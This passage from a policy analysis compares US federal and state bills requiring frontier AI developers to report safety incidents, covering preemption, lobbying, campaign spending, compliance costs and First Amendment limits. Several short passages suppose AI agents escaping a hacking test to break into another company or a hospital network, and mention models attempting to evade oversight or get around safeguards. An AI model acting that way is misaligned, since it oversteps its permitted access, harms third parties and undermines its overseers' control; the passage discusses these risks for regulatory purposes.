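| Agents escape a hacking test and break into another company | No report, according to Cal OES | 72 hours | 7 days |
| A test before release shows that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon | No report | No incident report | 7 days |

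The last row shows the largest difference. Moran's bill makes the discovery of some dangerous capabilities reportable in itself, so the company with the virus problem would have to tell the government within a week of its test. Under the FRONTIER Act, it could wait until it released the model, unless the finding belonged in one of its summaries of internal-use risk.

Moran's bill also covers near misses, when only luck or someone else's action prevented serious harm. If escaped AI agents reached a hospital's network but found it offline for maintenance, the developer would have to report the incident. The bill separately covers attempts to evade oversight or get around safeguards, except in some tests designed to provoke them. These attempts could generate far more reports than officials could read.

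Moran combines a maximum fine of $2 million a day with strong protection for companies that report. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer in court, and no government could use the information to regulate or penalize the developer. There are exceptions for responding to a danger and for enforcing the reporting duty. A state attorney general could still sue over the incident if the evidence came from another source.

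This should make companies more candid, for much the same reason that confidential reporting works in aviation. But the ban on using the information "to regulate" goes too far, because officials need such evidence to decide what to regulate. If five reports showed that a developer's test environments were unsafe, an agency might be unable to rely on them when writing a rule for that company. A narrower bill could forbid penalties based on a report filed promptly while letting agencies learn from it.

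### What states would lose

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risk, submitting to outside audits or verification of that work, and reporting safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the bill's targets. States could keep their laws on child safety, consumer protection and privacy, as well as their rules for buying and using AI themselves.

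The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose new obligations. Contrary to the sponsors' summary, California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new because they have existed since January 2026.

The bill also does not delay preemption. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, states would apparently lose their powers that day, but the federal channel for incident reports might not open until August 28, and developers would have until March 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire auditors. For up to six months, no government in the United States could require an incident report under these laws. The sponsors could easily avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

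The three areas, disclosure, audits and incident reports, do not cover the strictest state rules, such as SB 1047's ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model or a requirement to build a shutdown switch. States might therefore be free to pass a law like the one Newsom vetoed, even if they lost milder laws like the one he signed. A court could still find that such a ban obstructed the federal system, particularly the provisions on emergency orders. Whistleblower protections are also outside the three areas, so California and Illinois could probably keep theirs.

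As written, the federal duties exceed California's in nearly every respect, and they would apply even if states repealed their own laws. But state rules already have agencies to administer them, and New York's new office will collect its costs from developers, whereas most of the federal system would depend on future appropriations. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws with a federal version that "might not survive review." If a court struck down the federal duties and left the preemption in place, developers would be required to do less than they are now.

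Such mistakes do more harm when preemption is permanent. Under the June draft, states would have regained their powers after three years, and Congress would have had to decide whether to continue the federal system. Under the FRONTIER Act, states would have to wait for Congress to fix the system or restore their powers.

### Progress in the House

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further action as of early September. Saxena counted 11 AI bills that had cleared House committees by mid-September. One includes incident reports and outside audits, and sounds like the FRONTIER Act. A committee may have acted after LegiScan's last update, or Saxena may have meant a related bill, but in either case the full House had not voted.

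On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of a competing bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act.

The SAFE AI Act would also require frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create a "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models. It departs from the bargain behind Obernolte and Trahan's bills by letting states go further than the federal rules. Maloy says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Earlier in 2026, White House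 opposition helped stop a frontier safety bill in Utah's legislature.

Safety advocates had asked for much the same thing in September. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory independent audits, safety standards set by the government, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. A federal minimum would keep state laws in force if the federal system failed, but it gives developers and Republican leaders less reason to support the bill.

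H.R. 9925 will expire unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, 45 days after the November releases. Democrats then take control of Congress, which should give Trahan more influence over the next version and Obernolte less. Her colleagues may see little reason to give up state laws in exchange for federal duties, but any bill they pass will need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

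## Why few of these measures have become binding

Between 2023 and 2026, officials and legislators made at least 14 serious attempts to require, or at least invite, safety reports from AI developers.

| Measure | Who it covers | What they report | To whom and by when | Maximum penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar bill (2023) | Operators of high-impact systems | Design and safety plans | Commerce Department, before use and yearly | $300,000 or twice the transaction | Expired January 2025 |
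| Executive Order 14110 (2023) and BIS rule (2024) | Models above 10^26 operations, very large clusters | Training, weight security, red-team results | Commerce Department, quarterly under the proposed rule | One year in prison, $10,000 | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| AISI bills (2024) | Nobody | Nothing compulsory | None | None | Expired January 2025 |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Protocol, audit, compliance statement, incidents | Public and attorney general, incidents in 72 hours | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Newsom vetoed it |
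| Romney bill (2024) | Models above 10^26 operations | Safeguards, security, evaluation results | New Commerce office, before release | 10 years in prison, $1 million a day | Expired January 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York, first version (2025) | Over $100 million spent on frontier compute | Protocol, incidents | Public and state officials, incidents in 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Legislature replaced it in March 2026 |
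| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | Models above 10^26 operations | Whatever federal testers request | Energy Department, before release | No upper limit; at least $1 million a day | No committee vote |
| SB 53, California (2025) | Frontier developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, incidents | Public and Cal OES, incidents in 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force |
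| RAISE Act, final version (2026) | As in California | As in California, plus ownership | Public and new state office, incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | As in California | As in California, plus annual audit | Public and state officials, incidents in 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Phases in from January 2027 |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Models with advanced hacking ability | Early access to the model | Federal agencies, up to 30 days before trusted partners | None | Voluntary |
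| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | Over $500 million in revenue | Framework, outside assessment, incidents | Public and CAISI, incidents in 15 days | $1 million a day | Sponsors replaced it |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Three tiers of frontier developer | Framework, transparency reports, audit, incidents | Public and Commerce Department, incidents in 72 hours | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No House vote |
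| Moran bill (2026) | Models the commerce secretary selects | Incidents, near misses, some dangerous capabilities | Federal government, in 7 days | $2 million a day | Not enacted |

Utah's HB 286, Senator Warner's bill, the Senate draft of September 2026 and the outline of the SAFE AI Act have not become law either.

The three enacted laws share most of their text. They let developers write their own frameworks, reserve the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million. None lets an official stop a release. Two state bills would have banned unreasonably dangerous releases, but Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Governor Hochul had legislators remove the ban from the RAISE Act.

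Both strict and mild federal measures have failed. The AISI bills, which imposed no requirements on developers, expired on the same day as Romney's bill, which included prison penalties. Congress's failure to pass any of these measures therefore needs a separate explanation from the states' decisions to drop the strictest duties.

### How far the three laws reach

Only three of the 50 states, home to about a fifth of Americans, have these laws, but the laws also cover developers based elsewhere. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which the law firm takes to mean practically every major frontier developer in the world.

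OpenAI accepts that it is covered, since it has designated a framework under the California act. CSIS counts at least two xAI models above the compute threshold. Anthropic, Google and Meta easily pass the revenue test and have probably passed the compute test, though outsiders can only estimate this. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also pass the revenue test, so their status depends on how much computation they have used to train a single model.

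The laws do not cover DeepSeek if its models are still below 10^26 operations, as they were in late 2025. They also do not cover companies that build products on someone else's model without training their own, and they impose few requirements on well-funded laboratories with low revenue.

The laws cover nearly all of the leading American developers. A fourth state that copied the same text would add almost no companies, although it could add duties. The number of covered models should also grow. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The content of the laws remains limited, however, and only California's was in force in December 2026.

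### Lobbying and campaign money

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than a year earlier, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026).

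The company totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, so they don't show how much went toward safety bills. The companies also did not all lobby for the same outcome. Anthropic, which has supported several mandates, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter and OpenAI spent $1.2 million, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

The best evidence that lobbying mattered comes from New York. The American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, spent almost $60,000 on Google ads and at least $57,000 on Facebook ads against the RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. These are small sums, but people saw the Google ads more than six million times. Of 79 letters sent to legislators, 73 supported the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reports, yet Governor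 Hochul insisted on California's weaker text. Senator Gounardes told the paper that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations.

Hochul was also raising money for her reelection from both supporters and opponents of the bill. Bores co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000, and the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, helped her raise funds in San Francisco. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to either side's donations.

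Lobbying therefore explains much of why the state laws are mild, but it explains much less of what has happened in Congress. The leading developers asked for the AISI bills and didn't get them, while some of the largest technology companies wanted the 2025 moratorium on state laws and lost 99 to 1. Civil society and labor groups, as well as industry, opposed the Great American AI Act draft, according to the Washington Examiner. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argues that opponents of regulation have hurt their own cause, because a longer federal delay gives states more room to pass laws like the Illinois one.

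Campaign spending is a newer tactic. AI super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates, spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million together, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit affiliated with Public First (Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*), but has barred the use of its money on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried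 to Buy the Midterms*.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Estimates of pro-safety groups' spending to support him range from $15 million (Stan) to $19 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Bores lost in June by about 5,000 votes, according to The Information.

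But the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act himself. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks made him famous (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, won his race for the state Senate the same day.

Leading the Future also failed in the competitive November race where it spent the most, $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Most of the candidates it backed earlier in the year won their primaries, but AI groups usually support incumbents, who tend to win anyway.

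The spending could still deter legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that it is partly "sending a signal to other politicians." Any such effect is hard to measure, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. But it can't explain the early failures, because Leading the Future launched in August 2025, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 and seven months after the AISI bills died.

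### What voters think

In a March 2026 NBC News poll that Rogelberg cites, 57% of voters believed that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. The question was about AI in general, so someone worried mainly about jobs or electricity prices could agree without caring whether OpenAI files incident reports. The San Francisco Public Press reports that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, but doesn't say what they were asked. Few New Yorkers can have known the bill well, so their answers probably depended heavily on how the pollster described it.

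Voters can approve of AI regulation without considering it a priority. When Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, even after rising more than any other issue. Legislators seldom lose their seats for ignoring opinions that voters hold weakly, which gives organized groups more influence over the details of legislation. AI may be becoming more important to voters. On the day of the November election, they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan, though a nearby data center is a more immediate concern than a missing safety framework.

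### OpenAI, Anthropic and the incumbency charge

The two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have moved toward supporting mandates. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and SB 53, then endorsed the Illinois law and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Anthropic gave SB 1047 lukewarm support and endorsed SB 53. The two companies still often disagree. In April 2026 they were at odds over Illinois bills on liability for catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That September, Anthropic supported AI safety provisions in a Massachusetts economic development bill, while OpenAI and Google opposed them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

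Critics suspect that the companies want rules their rivals can't afford. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the researcher James Andrew Lewis told Earle. The suspicion is somewhat plausible for OpenAI's request to California. OpenAI wants the law to require monitoring and stronger cybersecurity while a model is in training, and it says its own new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). A smaller developer might struggle to pay for the same protections.

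The state laws passed so far exempt smaller developers from most duties, which weakens the charge that reporting laws protect large companies. The charge also doesn't explain why other incumbents resisted reporting laws. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Both should have welcomed such bills if reporting laws protected large companies in general.

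Anthropic's lobbying suggests a different kind of self-interest. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from everyone, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The bill would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and it would preempt some state laws (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026).

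Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the text left out some of what the company would like to see in law (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

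A company that had just lost access to its own market had reason to want limits on that power. Such limits would also protect small developers, so the company was not really trying to shut out competitors. A developer can therefore favor regulation in principle and still hold up a particular bill. Newsquawk, an investor news service relaying a report by Punchbowl, said that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their bill when disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

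### Competition with China

Ted Cruz and the White House have both argued that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. This is a serious objection to a bill like Romney's, which could delay a release for months.

Reporting laws involve no such delay. A developer can publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, and an incident report to Cal OES takes a few paragraphs. The laws formally apply to Chinese developers that meet the same tests and serve users in the three states, though an attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine from a company with no American assets. Fear of China does not appear to have been decisive, since Romney, one of the politicians most worried about foreign rivals, proposed a Preserving American Dominance in AI Act that would have given the government a veto over releases.

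### Compliance costs

BIS estimated that its 2024 reporting rule would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that would cost $1 million, less than OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in one quarter of 2026.

The state laws require more. Suppose a developer employs ten people at $400,000 each to write its framework and reports, and pays $2 million for the Illinois audit. That would total $6 million, which is 1.2% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer and 0.06% for one with $10 billion in revenue. Crowell & Moring advises clients to build a single compliance program for all three states, so the cost should not triple.

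However, paperwork costs companies less than duties that make them change what they do, such as securing their training systems or delaying a release. Publishing a promise also creates a legal risk that an estimate in working hours leaves out, because an attorney general can later use the promise against the company. These burdens probably explain much of the resistance to SB 1047, which combined duties to act with penalties based on training costs. They don't explain which measures passed. Illinois enacted the most expensive of the three laws with no votes against it in the state House, while Congress failed to pass the AISI bills, which would have cost developers nothing.

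### The difficulty of measuring risk

Trade groups opposed Illinois's audit requirement partly because there were no agreed safety standards. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which supports the law, accepts that safety benchmarks "remain contested and elusive."

Suppose, for example, that a company gives 20 novices its new model and 20 others only a search engine, and asks both groups to plan the steps for growing a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Nine succeed with the model and five without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about –9 to +49 points, so the model might give no help or might be seriously dangerous. Larger groups would narrow the range, but the company would still have to decide how well the stand-in represents a real weapon.

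An official who must approve or forbid the release has to reach a verdict from this evidence, while a reporting law can simply require the developer to disclose the two numbers and describe the test. That is a good reason for legislators to prefer reports to licenses, and it is consistent with what the states did, but it is a poor reason to require nothing, since legislators and researchers need such results to develop better measures. The difficulty of judging test results also doesn't apply to most incident reports. A developer doesn't need a benchmark to know that someone has stolen its model's weights or that its agents have broken into another company, yet Congress has not required developers to report even these incidents.

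### The First Amendment

The Constitution limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. The leading recent case is *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which the federal appeals court for California and other western states decided in September 2024. It concerned a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they enforced their rules.

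The trial court had applied a lenient test from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case on advertising by lawyers. Under that test, a state can generally make a business disclose uncontroversial facts about its own products or services if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. The appeals court held that the test did not apply because the reports made companies express opinions on disputed political subjects. It applied strict scrutiny, under which a state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and found that California would probably lose. The state later settled and agreed not to enforce those reporting requirements.

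By that reasoning, a bioweapons test result is probably a fact about a product, while a framework's judgments about acceptable risk are closer to opinion. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court blocked a requirement that online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce the risk. That requirement resembles a frontier AI framework more closely than the social media reports do.

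California would have decent answers to a First Amendment challenge. The children's law pushed companies to judge and restrict lawful speech, whereas a bioweapons assessment concerns a physical danger, and few state interests are more compelling than preventing mass deaths. Confidential incident reports should be even easier to defend, because they resemble the accident reports that governments have long required from other industries. The framework requirements are the most vulnerable part of the laws, and a court could strike them down while leaving the rest in place.

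The First Amendment does not explain past failures well. Newsom didn't mention it when he vetoed SB 1047, 25 days after the *X Corp.* decision, and all three states passed their laws after that decision. The First Amendment also has little bearing on a ban on dangerous releases, which mainly regulates what a company does with its product. It matters more for the future, since a developer could use it to challenge these laws.

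### Voluntary disclosure as a substitute

Legislators may see little need for a mandate if companies already publish frameworks and test results. The Trump administration has acted on roughly that view, with its voluntary testing framework and the accord of September 29, 2026. Senate talks on a binding law had stalled by the same day, but the accord probably did not cause this, because the senators were already divided over who should test the models and how much power the government should have.

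Voluntary disclosure is least reliable when a company has bad news to report, as California's complaint about OpenAI's undisclosed losses of control suggests. A company can also stop disclosing whenever a rival seems to gain an advantage by not disclosing.

In the states, contrary to this explanation, voluntary practice helped legislation. California built SB 53 on documents that leading developers were already publishing, which made the law easy for them to follow and gave Anthropic a reason to support it. Voluntary practice and legal requirements have since become harder to tell apart. Crowell & Moring describes OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework as voluntary, but OpenAI designed it to match the state laws and released it on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315.
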